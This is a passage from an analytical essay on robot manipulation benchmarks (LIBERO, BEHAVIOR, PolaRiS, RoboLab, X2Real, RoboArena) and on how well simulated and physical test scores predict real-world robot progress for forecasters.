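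*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that 61 teams entered. The best team succeeded in 10.8% of simulated trials, compared with 0.8% for the organisers' rule-based program and 0% for their program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The top three teams then got three trials each in a real apartment, on a wheeled robot called Stretch. The simulation winner completed one trial and the other two teams completed none. The organisers' rule-based program also completed one, and their trained program completed two, despite having completed none in simulation.

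Yenamandra and colleagues conclude that simulation predicted the real results, because the simulation winner was the only team with a successful run. The success of their own trained program is evidence against this. Three trials are too few to settle the question, because one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. The organisers also loosened the rules slightly in the apartment, stopping a trial after three collisions instead of one.

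One of the organisers calls the contest "a middling success" in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* Much of the work went into fixing simulator bugs, and at $25,000 the robot was probably still too expensive for most teams to buy and practise on. The organiser would now choose a robot at less than a tenth of the price, with instructions for testing it at home. The organisers also struggled to find a task that was "hard but not too hard; real but not too real". The contest gives forecasters one year of results and nine physical trials of outside entries.

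### Publishing the whole procedure

If robots can't all travel to one place, laboratories can try to build the same test in many places. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) set out to specify such a test completely, from training data to scoring, in *UMI-Bench 1.0*. UMI stands for Universal Manipulation Interface, a way of recording demonstrations with a handheld gripper that carries a camera. The benchmark has ten tabletop tasks, including stamping a card, pouring beans, sorting mahjong tiles and folding trousers. It comes with about 20,000 demonstrations, so every entrant can train on the same data, and each policy gets 50 physical trials per task.

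The operator resets each scene using a photograph and a file that lists each object's position, orientation, appearance and material. A board on the table, marked in 5 cm squares, shows where to place the objects. The policy receives images only from wrist cameras on a standard mount, which removes the problem that disrupted PhAIL's ranking. Human scorers judge the final resting state, so an object that lands in the right place and then tips over doesn't count. Half or nearly half of the trials in most tasks use unfamiliar objects, and many use unfamiliar positions, to test whether policies can do more than repeat their training.

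This procedure deals with most of the differences described above if the other laboratory buys the same arm, gripper and camera mount. Several of the paper's authors work at Lumos Robotics, so an unconnected laboratory still needs to get the same scores to show that the procedure works.

The COMPARE Ecosystem, a community backed by the US National Science Foundation, is working on more basic problems, such as agreeing on what counts as a "grasp" or a "success". *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem*, an account of one of its meetings, separates three levels of reproduction: assembling the same setup, getting it to run, and getting the same numbers. Robotics has many safety standards but few for how well a robot handles objects. Touch sensors have no common data format, so their makers and users struggle to compare readings.

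COMPARE's participants want shared definitions and round-robin tests, in which several laboratories repeat the same experiment. The tests would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the laboratory, which forecasters badly need to know. Some of the software work is further along. *XPolicyLab* (2026), for example, lets developers connect a policy once and run it in two simulated tests and one physical test.

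### Repeatable but narrow

The more tightly a benchmark fixes its scenes, the less useful its score is for predicting performance elsewhere. Developers can also tune their robots to a known table and set of objects. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* and propose fixing the rules for generating scenes instead of the scenes themselves. Their robots open doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf. A program generates a random layout from up to 82 kinds of insert, and any laboratory can rebuild that layout from a code number.

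The study ran 568 trials in laboratories in two countries, using two robots with different software, Boston Dynamics' Spot and a Stretch. Spot opened 88% of drawers across all layouts, and Stretch opened 64%. But Spot opened only 65% on one small set of layouts, and Stretch opened 71% on another, so an unlucky choice of layouts could have reversed the ranking. One researcher rebuilt the shared layouts in both places, so the study can't show how much the results would change if each laboratory set up the layouts itself.

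The uncertainty in a robot's average score has two parts:

variance = (σ² + B / J) / K

K is the number of layouts, J the number of attempts at each task, σ² the variation in success between layouts, and B the chance variation between attempts. More attempts shrink only the B term, so even unlimited attempts leave a variance of σ²/K, which only new layouts can reduce. A laboratory that repeats one scene a thousand times will get a precise score for that scene but learn little about how the robot would do in others.

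Making new layouts takes time, and comparing robots on different layouts adds noise. With the number of layouts in this study, the robots had to differ by about 33 points on doors for the comparison to be reliable. Gläßer and colleagues calculate that sharing half the layouts between the robots would lower this to 26, but would let developers see some of the test in advance. RoboArena, by contrast, uses no standard scenes.

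Random layouts make it easier to measure progress over time. If IKEA still sells the shelf, a laboratory in 2028 could generate new layouts with the same program and compare its robot's score with the 2026 scores, without rebuilding the old scenes or finding a working 2026 robot.

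## LIBERO: a simulated benchmark with near-perfect scores

A simulator can give every laboratory the same robot, table, camera and objects. Most developers of vision-language-action models now report a score on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The best scores rose from about 76% to 97% in eight months. But some policies with near-perfect LIBERO scores fail most of the time when an object starts a few centimetres from its usual place.

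### Four suites and 50 demonstrations per task

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created the LIBERO benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another without keeping the earlier training data. They wanted to know which skills carry over to new tasks and which the robot forgets.

LIBERO builds its tasks by combining common phrases from descriptions of filmed human activities with objects available in the simulator. Each task has a formal goal, such as the bowl being in the drawer. A trial succeeds when every part of the goal is true, so nobody has to judge the result.

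The 130 tasks form four suites. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl only by its location. In the Object suite, the robot must pick up a different item in each task. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same places and changes what the robot must do with them. These three suites have ten tasks each. The fourth has 90 short tasks and ten longer ones, and researchers usually use only the longer ones, known as LIBERO-Long. For every task, people recorded 50 demonstrations by controlling the simulated arm.

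Developers of vision-language-action models mostly ignore the lifelong-learning part of LIBERO. They fine-tune a policy on the 500 demonstrations in each ten-task suite, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes for OpenVLA-OFT, and test it on the same tasks. The usual test has 50 trials for each of 40 tasks, or 2,000 in total, and the headline score is the average success rate over the four suites.

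### From 76% to 99%

*OpenVLA* (2024) was one of the first papers to use LIBERO this way. The 2023 paper has no comparable score because it averaged success over successive stages of training. The table below combines figures from *PLaW-VLA* (2026), *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (2025), *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), *E0.5* (2026) and *SAGE-3D* (2026).

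| Date | Policy | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenVLA | 76.5% |
| November 2024 | CLIP-RT | 93.1% |
| February 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% |
| July 2025 | VOTE | 98.0% |
| October 2026 | E0.5 | 98.9% |
| November 2026 | SAGE-3D | 99.0% |

The differences among the last few rows mean very little. At a success rate of 98%, 2,000 trials leave a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, not counting differences between training runs. *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026) trained one small policy from three random starts, and its average ranged from 94.6% to 96.75%. Some developers also choose which version of a policy to report by looking at the test results. *StarVLA* (2026), for example, describes testing a policy every 10,000 training steps and reporting the best average.

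LIBERO scores repeat well, unlike the results of most physical tests. *vla-eval* (2026) reports new LIBERO runs of six published policies. Five scored within 0.8 points of their published figures, and the sixth, an unofficial copy of GR00T N1.6, scored 2.1 points below the published figure.

### Nearly the same scenes in training and testing

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test reuses the instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals from training, and only the starting positions differ slightly. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences in the ten Object tasks. In six of them, the target object sits in exactly the same place in all 50 test scenes, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. Every test position lies within 5 mm of one in the demonstrations.

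A policy can therefore score well by learning 40 routines and picking the right one. Sendai and colleagues built MINERVA around this idea. It can't read instructions, so it receives a number that identifies the task instead. It scores 95.1% with 0.54 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 7,700 times fewer than π0.5. When the researchers shuffled the task numbers, its success rate fell to near chance. Liu and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2023, when full task descriptions helped their policies no more than task labels did.

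By contrast, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model, trained to control a robot arm, that scores 74.4%. Ranked by LIBERO average, it would fall well below MINERVA. *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists three more policies that reach the top scores without pretraining on robot data, so the benchmark can no longer measure what such pretraining adds. The Toyota researchers found that this pretraining helped mostly under changed conditions, which standard LIBERO doesn't include.

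Zhou and colleagues give examples of memorised behaviour. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing.

Their term for this, "rote memorization", is a little too strong, because the policies do use the camera images. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blacked out all the images in *LIBERO-Plus*, success fell to almost zero. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, using the camera on the wrist. But the policies seem to depend on the scene looking much as it did in training.

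### Moving the object, the camera or the arm

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings or the task itself. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it, with 50 trials per task. When they moved the objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to 0% and π0.5 to 38%. Scores fell similarly when they asked for a different object or action, even one that appeared elsewhere in the training data.

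Fei and colleagues tested ten policies while changing one of seven things at a time. Four of them show the range of results:

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| External camera moved | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
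| Lighting changed | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background changed | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Noise added to images | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Some of these changes are large. The camera may move to twice its original distance or rotate around the scene by 15° or more. Rewording the instruction lowered success less, but this doesn't necessarily mean the policies understand language. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction, and when the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero.

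Nobody had trained these policies to cope with such changes, so Fei and colleagues tested whether training would help by fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus, their benchmark of 10,030 tasks altered in these seven ways, rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With the camera moved, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Varied training data therefore fixes some of these weaknesses but not all.

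A policy might also fail because the altered task is impossible, for example if the arm can't reach the object's new position. Ide and colleagues moved the target 4 to 12 cm and, to avoid this problem, kept only the 27 of 50 placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and π0.5 scored about the same on the standard LIBERO scenes (97.8% and 98.2%), but X-VLA fell to 22.1% on these placements, while π0.5 fell only to 89.5%.

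The number of movements π0.5 executes between observations matters even more here than on the standard scenes. Its 89.5% score was with ten movements, and it scored only 40.2% with 50. Further fine-tuning can also do harm that the standard score doesn't show. On one task, it cut π0.5's success with moved objects from 93.3% to 34.7%, while the standard score stayed at 100%.

LIBERO-Plus is also flawed, because its software adds stray text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to about 85% of the instructions. When Ide and colleagues removed this text, one version of the policy SmolVLA improved its score from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object tasks. Eight of the ten policies they tested changed by no more than 8.2 points, but the original scores of the two SmolVLA versions partly measured how they responded to the stray text.

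More variants have followed. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) presents one that alters the robot's hardware setup. One alteration lowered the score of a policy called MolmoAct on the Spatial suite from 86.6% to 4.2%, and another made no difference. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) describes a test that compares each policy's score with its score without alterations. These variants help developers find weaknesses, but each one starts without earlier scores that could show a trend.

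The best systems are also improving on the altered tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. *SCOPE* (2026) tested programs written by a language model on LIBERO tasks with moved objects. The programs succeeded in more than 99% of trials on tasks such as picking up butter and turning on a stove.

### Extending the LIBERO line

In February 2025, a forecaster could have drawn a line from OpenVLA's 76.5% to OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1%. A straight one passes 100% by the end of March. It makes more sense to extrapolate the failure rate, which fell from 23.5% to 2.9% in eight months, halving about every 2.65 months:

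failure rate ≈ 23.5% · 2^(−t / 2.65)

Here t is the number of months since June 2024. For November 2026, the formula gives one failure in about 8,000 trials, but SAGE-3D failed in about one in 100. Progress slowed partly because a few tasks stayed difficult. Two of the 40 tasks, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet and a longer one with a mug and a pudding, accounted for nine of E0.5's 22 failures.

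But the line would have been misleading even if it had predicted the scores correctly. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning method, so the line mainly measures how well developers could train a policy on 40 fixed tasks. A forecaster who took 97% to mean that robots could nearly always handle objects on a table would have been badly wrong.

The improvement from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT was still real, since their scores on LIBERO-Plus are 15.6% and 69.6%, a bigger gain than on the original LIBERO. But the best LIBERO-Plus scores are a poor basis for a trend line, because most of the apparent progress seems to come from testing a model that the first comparison had left out. The best score rose from 79.5% in the LIBERO-Plus paper to 87.8% a year later, but π0.5, which came out in April 2025, before LIBERO-Plus existed, scores 85.7% in the later comparison.

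### Cheap comparisons of training methods

Testing a robot on its training tasks makes sense for lifelong learning, because there is no other way to find out whether it has forgotten them. In Liu and colleagues' first experiments, simply fine-tuning a policy on each task in turn was unexpectedly better for learning new tasks than the special algorithms for lifelong learning, though those algorithms did reduce forgetting.

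LIBERO also makes it quicker to compare training methods. Sendai and colleagues could train a policy in about two hours on one graphics processor and then run 2,000 trials. On a physical robot, at five minutes each, the trials alone would take 167 hours, so few laboratories could repeat such an experiment to check whether a small difference was real. In the simulator, the team found that planning 8 movements at a time instead of 16 lowered the score by 3.2 points. They also compared two common ways of training a policy to produce movements. The simpler method looked 1.7 points worse in a single run but was 0.3 points better over three runs, a difference well within the noise.

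Simulated tests tend to saturate quickly when developers train and test policies in the same scenes, as NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* also argues. Developers can instead train on real data and use the simulator only for testing, as in *RoboLab*, or they can make the tasks much harder.

### BEHAVIOR: whole chores in simulated homes

*BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, and its successor, BEHAVIOR-1K, has 1,000. In the annual BEHAVIOR Challenge, a two-armed robot has to move between rooms and cook, clean or tidy up. The 2025 contest used 50 tasks, and the people who recorded the demonstrations took more than six minutes per task on average.

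BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the average share of each task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. A robot that achieves three of four sub-goals gets 0.75 for that trial. If there are several ways to complete a task, the score uses the one the robot came closest to completing. Partial credit helps distinguish weak policies from each other, but a Q-score of 0.5 could mean that a robot finishes half its tasks or leaves every task half done, so the rate of fully completed tasks matters too. The 2026 results in the table come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who finished second.

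| Contest and place | Team | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, 2nd | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025, 4th | The North Star | 0.120 | 7.6% |
| 2026, 1st | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, 2nd | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, 3rd | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The winning success rate nearly quadrupled in a year, but the test also changed. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks instead of 50 and seven homes instead of three, and it cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. When He and colleagues ran their system on the 50 tasks from 2025, it completed 38.1%, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner on the public test scenes. Their system also had less time, so the improvement is large even without the new tasks, of which it completed 43.8%.

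It is unclear how much of this would carry over to an unfamiliar chore, since entrants get 200 demonstrations of every task. He and colleagues trained 17 add-ons for different groups of tasks and used rules for particular tasks and stages. Their basic policy, trained on all 100 tasks without the add-ons, completed 21.3%. Scores on public test scenes also need some caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS completed 45.4% of trials on the public scenes. The official entry under that name completed 32.0% on the hidden ones, though the two versions may differ.

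General-purpose language models are already competitive here. He and colleagues cite a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. In its developers' own test, the system completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one trial each. Preparation and control averaged 70 million tokens and more than 400 minutes per task, so repeating the test often would be expensive.

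A straight line through the two winning success rates gives 84% for 2027, and an S-shaped curve gives about 86%. If the organisers keep the same tasks, scores on BEHAVIOR could also approach 100% within a few years. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the rules changed between them. The difference in rules is easier to correct for than it would be in a physical contest, because the 2025 winner has released its code. Someone could run that code under the 2026 rules and measure a year's progress on the same tasks.

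## RoboLab and PolaRiS: simulators checked against real robots

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several policies on 90 LIBERO tasks and ran 4,500 simulated trials with each. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% in simulation, but on a physical arm some did well and others badly.

PolaRiS and NVIDIA's RoboLab instead use simulation to test policies trained mainly on data from real robots. Such a test is useful if its results match those from physical tests. Its builders can check this by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots.

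### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from how the arm responds to commands. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) took the recorded commands of a real robot picking up a Coke can and replayed them in a simulator. With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper missed the can. It picked up the can only after they adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to make the arm follow the recorded path.

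Simulators can also leave out delays. A real robot acts on a camera image that is already slightly old, and its arm takes time to respond. A simulator can pause while the policy computes its next movement, which makes the test too easy if anything in the scene is moving.

Simulated camera images also differ from real ones in ways that people hardly notice, such as missing shadows between objects. Some policies are very sensitive to these differences. One, Octo-Base, never succeeded at a task when the simulated arm had its standard colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials after Li and colleagues recoloured the arm to match the real one. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than a rival policy's, as the simulator had predicted.

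Contact is harder to simulate. Whether a grasp holds depends on friction, the object's exact shape and how much the fingertips compress, and simulator builders mostly guess these values. When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass and the friction of the fingers, success rates changed by up to 15%. Cloth, cables and bags are harder still, because the simulator must also compute how they bend and fold. PolaRiS, RoboLab and the tests by Li and colleagues all leave them out.

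Jain and colleagues tried to find out which of these causes matters most by mixing real and simulated parts in one trial. When a policy saw real images but the arm followed the simulated arm's movements, performance didn't drop. When it saw simulated images and the arm moved as in reality, performance fell by about 25% over three tasks. They conclude that images are the main problem, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, because the gripper touched real objects in the first case and simulated ones in the second. Inaccurate simulation of contact could therefore account for some of the drop. They also tested only one policy this way.

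### Correlation and ranking

Researchers usually measure the agreement between simulated and physical results in two ways. The first is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

Rᵢ is the success rate of policy i on the physical robot, Sᵢ is its success rate in the simulator, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies. If the results lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1, no matter how steep the line is or where it starts.

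The second measure, Spearman's correlation, applies the same formula to ranks (first, second, third) instead of success rates. Li and colleagues prefer the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which accounts for how serious each ranking mistake is. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real-robot success rate from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across policies. Swapping two policies that are 50 points apart therefore raises MMRV much more than swapping two that are one point apart.

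Here is an invented example with four policies and two simulators:

| Success rate | Physical robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Policy 3 | 70% | 7% | 4% |
| Policy 4 | 90% | 9% | 30% |

Both simulators rank the policies perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. The Pearson correlation is 1 for simulator A and 0.83 for simulator B. Yet the policies succeed 60% of the time on average on physical robots, compared with 6% in simulator A and 9% in simulator B. Simulator B also overstates the improvement from policy 3 to policy 4. The success rate rises more than sevenfold in the simulator, but only from 70% to 90% on physical robots.

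### From SIMPLER to PolaRiS

The approach goes back to SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that Li and colleagues built in 2024. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm. For six policies on one robot, the simulated results had an average correlation of 0.92 with the physical results and an MMRV of 0.056. However, three of the six were the same model at different stages of training, one of them barely trained, and policies that differ so much are easy to rank. A flat photograph also works only with a fixed camera, whereas most current policies rely on a camera that moves with the wrist.

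PolaRiS solves the camera problem by scanning the whole scene. Someone films the room for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view to give the scale. Software then uses a technique called Gaussian splatting to turn the video into many small coloured disks, which together can show the scene from any angle. The software also derives a solid surface from the disks, so simulated objects can rest on the table or bump into it. A separate scan of the robot, needed only once, provides disks that move with the parts of the arm.

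A generative model produces 3D shapes of the movable objects from a few photographs. The user then arranges the objects and writes the rule for success. Friction comes from the simulator's defaults, and mass from a default density unless the user enters a better figure. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total.

Testing in these scenes alone didn't rank policies reliably, so the team recorded about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and briefly trained every policy on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. None of the test scenes or objects appear in these demonstrations, because the training is meant to adapt the policies to simulated images without teaching them the tasks. Too much of it makes the simulated results agree less well with the real ones. The physical robots ran the original policies, so the comparison is between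 two slightly different versions of each policy.

The published version of Jain, Zhang and colleagues' *POLARIS* compares five policies on six tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting food in a bowl. The team ran 20 physical trials of each policy on each task, for a total of 600, and more than 93,000 trials in simulation. Running 93,000 physical trials at five minutes each would take 7,750 hours. The comparison uses partial credit instead of success rates, with policies earning points for reaching, lifting and placing an object.

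The average correlation was 0.83, down from 0.9 in the 2025 preprint. The team also compared four of the policies' simulator scores with their scores in RoboArena, which collects physical trials from many laboratories, and found a correlation of 0.98. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for ranking policies but see "lots of room for improvement in matching absolute policy performance". One policy, PaliGemma, did much worse in the simulator than its physical results suggested, perhaps because it had no earlier training on robot data.

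The ranking also seems fairly robust to errors in the simulator's physics. When the team randomly changed friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. But every policy's score fell, so the absolute scores depend on physical details that nobody has measured exactly.

### RoboLab: scenes from a catalogue

*RoboLab* builds its scenes from a catalogue of detailed 3D objects instead of scanning real rooms. Building a scene takes minutes. A person can arrange the objects by hand, or a language model can arrange them from a theme such as "messy counter". The language model describes the layout in phrases like "the apple is on the plate", and a program converts these into positions. The simulator then briefly applies gravity to the scene. If an object moves more than about 2 cm, the language model gets an error message and tries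 again.

RoboLab has 120 pick-and-place tasks selected by hand. In one, the robot has to put an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl. Unlike PolaRiS, RoboLab tests policies that have had no training in simulation. The developers fine-tuned five policies only on DROID, a large set of recordings from one type of real robot arm, and ran each one ten times per task.

π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials, π0-FAST in 15.5%, GR00T N1.6 in 7.2%, π0 in 5.0% and PaliGemma in 3.4%. The low scores leave plenty of room for improvement, and the simulator makes it cheap to find out what causes failures. With vaguer instructions, for example, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%. On two easy tasks, it succeeded 85% of the time when the external camera had moved but only 60% of the time when the wrist camera had.

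RoboLab's developers compared its success rates with RoboArena's ratings for the four policies that had both, rather than repeating its tasks on a physical robot. The policies ranked in the same order on both, so the Spearman correlation was 1.00, but the Pearson correlation was 0.68. The developers consider the ranking the better measure here because RoboArena's ratings are not success rates. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether π0.5's 28.0% success rate in RoboLab is higher or lower than it would be on a physical robot.

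### X2Real: one policy on eight tasks

The Chinese company X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and physical scores in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The company compared scores for a single policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, across eight tasks. The correlation therefore shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this policy. Unlike the PolaRiS result, it doesn't show how well the simulator predicts which of several policies is best.

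The 0.84 correlation is for partial credit. For success rates, the correlation was 0.96 on five simpler tasks but 0.74 when three tasks that need precise movements were included. X Square had matched the simulated arm's path to the real one within millimetres, so most of the remaining differences probably come from other sources, such as the simulated contact or images.

Two of the tasks show that success rates can hide a large gap between the simulator and reality when the robot can keep retrying, and exaggerate it when one mistake can ruin the trial. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of physical trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the physical robot usually picked the spoon up on the first try, while the simulated one often needed many attempts, ten in one example. When the task was to put a pair of glasses on a shelf, the physical robot succeeded 70% of the time and the simulated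 one never did. A failed attempt in the simulator could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy could not recover from that.

### World models as simulators

A newer kind of simulator, called a world model, is a neural network that learns from video to predict what the camera will show after the robot makes a given movement. The policy chooses a movement, the world model produces the next images, and the policy responds to them. Since nobody has to program physical rules or specify masses or friction, world models could eventually handle cloth and liquids, which conventional simulators struggle with.

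The evidence so far is mixed. Jain and colleagues tested an open model called Ctrl-World, whose videos often showed made-up events when the gripper touched something. People had trouble scoring the videos, and the MMRV was 0.23, about four times SIMPLER's, though on different policies and tasks. According to a reading log, *RoboWorld + PolaRiS* (2026), PolaRiS and a newer world model, RoboWorld, have correlations of 0.9 to 0.99, but the calibration doesn't carry over to new settings as easily as the simulators do. As of August, RoboWorld's developers had not released its code or the trained network.

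### The same four policies

The results from PolaRiS and RoboLab both agree with RoboArena's, but they are not fully independent evidence because both comparisons use the same four policies: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma. These policies are also closely related, since all four are vision-language-action models trained on the same DROID recordings and three belong to one family.

With only four policies, the simulated and real rankings could also match by luck. There are 24 ways to order four policies, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right about 4% of the time. The correlations are even less certain. A standard approximation, which is rough for so few points, gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to almost 1 for PolaRiS's correlation of 0.98, and −0.81 to 0.99 for RoboLab's 0.68. The order within RoboLab is also partly uncertain, because π0 and PaliGemma were only 19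 successes apart in 1,200 trials each.

PolaRiS's own physical trials are better evidence because they cover six separate scenes and a fifth policy, though that policy is an early version of π0 and adds little variety. SIMPLER's correct prediction about the gift-wrapped arm also counts in favour of simulators, because the researchers hadn't yet tried that situation on a physical robot.

The leaderboard has meanwhile moved far beyond the policies in these comparisons. NVIDIA now lists 21 entries for RoboLab, including these:

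| Policy | Kind | Success rate | Among the four compared with RoboArena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Agentic language model | 86.0% | No |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic language model | 57.1% | No |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 49.2% | No |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | No |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 28.0% | Yes |
| π0-FAST | Vision-language-action model | 15.5% | Yes |
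| π0 | Vision-language-action model | 5.0% | Yes |
| PaliGemma | Vision-language-action model | 3.4% | Yes |

An agentic language model works through a task in steps and reacts to the results, while a world action model predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. The published correlation is based on four policies, which rank 15th, 18th, 20th and last. NVIDIA still describes the ranking as strongly correlated with physical results, but the RoboLab paper provides no evidence of this for the top 14 places.

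The simulator could easily misrank different kinds of policy. Suppose a vision-language-action model succeeds in 70% of physical trials and an agentic language model in 60%. If unrealistic images lower the vision-language-action model's success rate by 30 points in the simulator and the language model's by only 5, the language model will rank higher, at 55% to 40%. Octo-Base and PaliGemma show that such losses vary a lot even among fairly similar policies. PolaRiS's extra training reduces these losses, but outside testers can't apply it to a language model whose developer keeps the network private.

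Some advantages may also exist only in simulation. AMP1 appears to use depth images, which a simulator can supply without the noise of a real depth camera. When X Square had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot, Astra succeeded in 36.2% of trials under unfamiliar conditions, slightly more than the company's best policy at 34.3%. But Astra took more than 30 seconds over each decision, and the simulation paused while it worked. With that delay, a physical robot would be slow at handling objects that stayed still and would fail to catch something on a moving turntable.

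There is even less evidence for tasks that depend on contact. RoboLab consists of picking and placing, and RoboArena mostly does too, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* In PolaRiS, a robot told to scrub a frying pan gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan. Agreement between such tests can't show that a simulator would correctly rank robots at scrubbing, folding or plugging in a charger. X2Real simulates some harder contact tasks, but agreement broke down on the three precise ones that X Square checked physically.

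### What a forecaster can use

These simulators can already rank similar policies reasonably well on tasks with rigid objects. They also make it easy to rerun old policies alongside new ones. If a newer policy does much better than an old one across many scenes, it is probably better on a physical robot too. That inference is weaker when the two policies are of different kinds, and a few dozen physical trials with AMP1 and π0.5 on the same tasks would be a good check.

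Simulated success rates can't yet replace physical ones. If RoboLab's best score rises from 28% to 86%, the physical improvement could be larger or smaller, because a simulator can rank policies in the same order as real-world tests without matching the differences between their success rates. A curve fitted to simulated scores therefore gives the rate of improvement in simulation, not on physical robots. Predicting when a robot will complete a task 99% of the time is even harder, because rare failures often come from slips and odd contacts, which simulators reproduce least accurately.

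Combining physical and simulated trials may help. *X2Real Technical Report* mentions a method called SureSim, which estimates a physical success rate and its uncertainty from a few paired physical trials and many simulated ones. The physical trials show how far off the simulator is, and the simulated ones reduce the noise. Testers need fewer physical trials when the two agree more closely, but they still need some for each new kind of policy or task.

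## RoboArena: ranking robot policies by head-to-head trials in many labs

The PolaRiS and RoboLab papers both compare their simulators with *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which ranks policies using physical trials from many laboratories. Most physical benchmarks try to make every test identical. RoboArena requires only that the two policies in a pair attempt the same task in the same scene, one after the other. The next pair can get a different task in another country. The idea comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed language models and pick the better answer.

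### One comparison, step by step

An evaluator with a suitable robot requests two policies from a central server. The server picks them at random and sends only the network addresses of the computers that run them, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator then arranges some objects, perhaps after wheeling the robot to another room, and types an instruction, such as to put some toy ducks in a mug. Policy A controls the robot until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The evaluator then returns everything as closely as possible to its starting position, and policy B attempts the same task.

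Afterwards the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 (no progress) to 100 (task completed), picks the one that did better, and writes a short explanation. Evaluators decide for themselves what "better" means. In one comparison, both policies picked up a cup they should have pushed, and the evaluator preferred the one that then returned to its starting pose, because the other kept grabbing the cup. In 11% of the comparisons in the 2025 study, the preference didn't match the progress scores. Preferences capture things a success rate misses, such as hesitation and clumsy retries, but they also make the ranking partly subjective.

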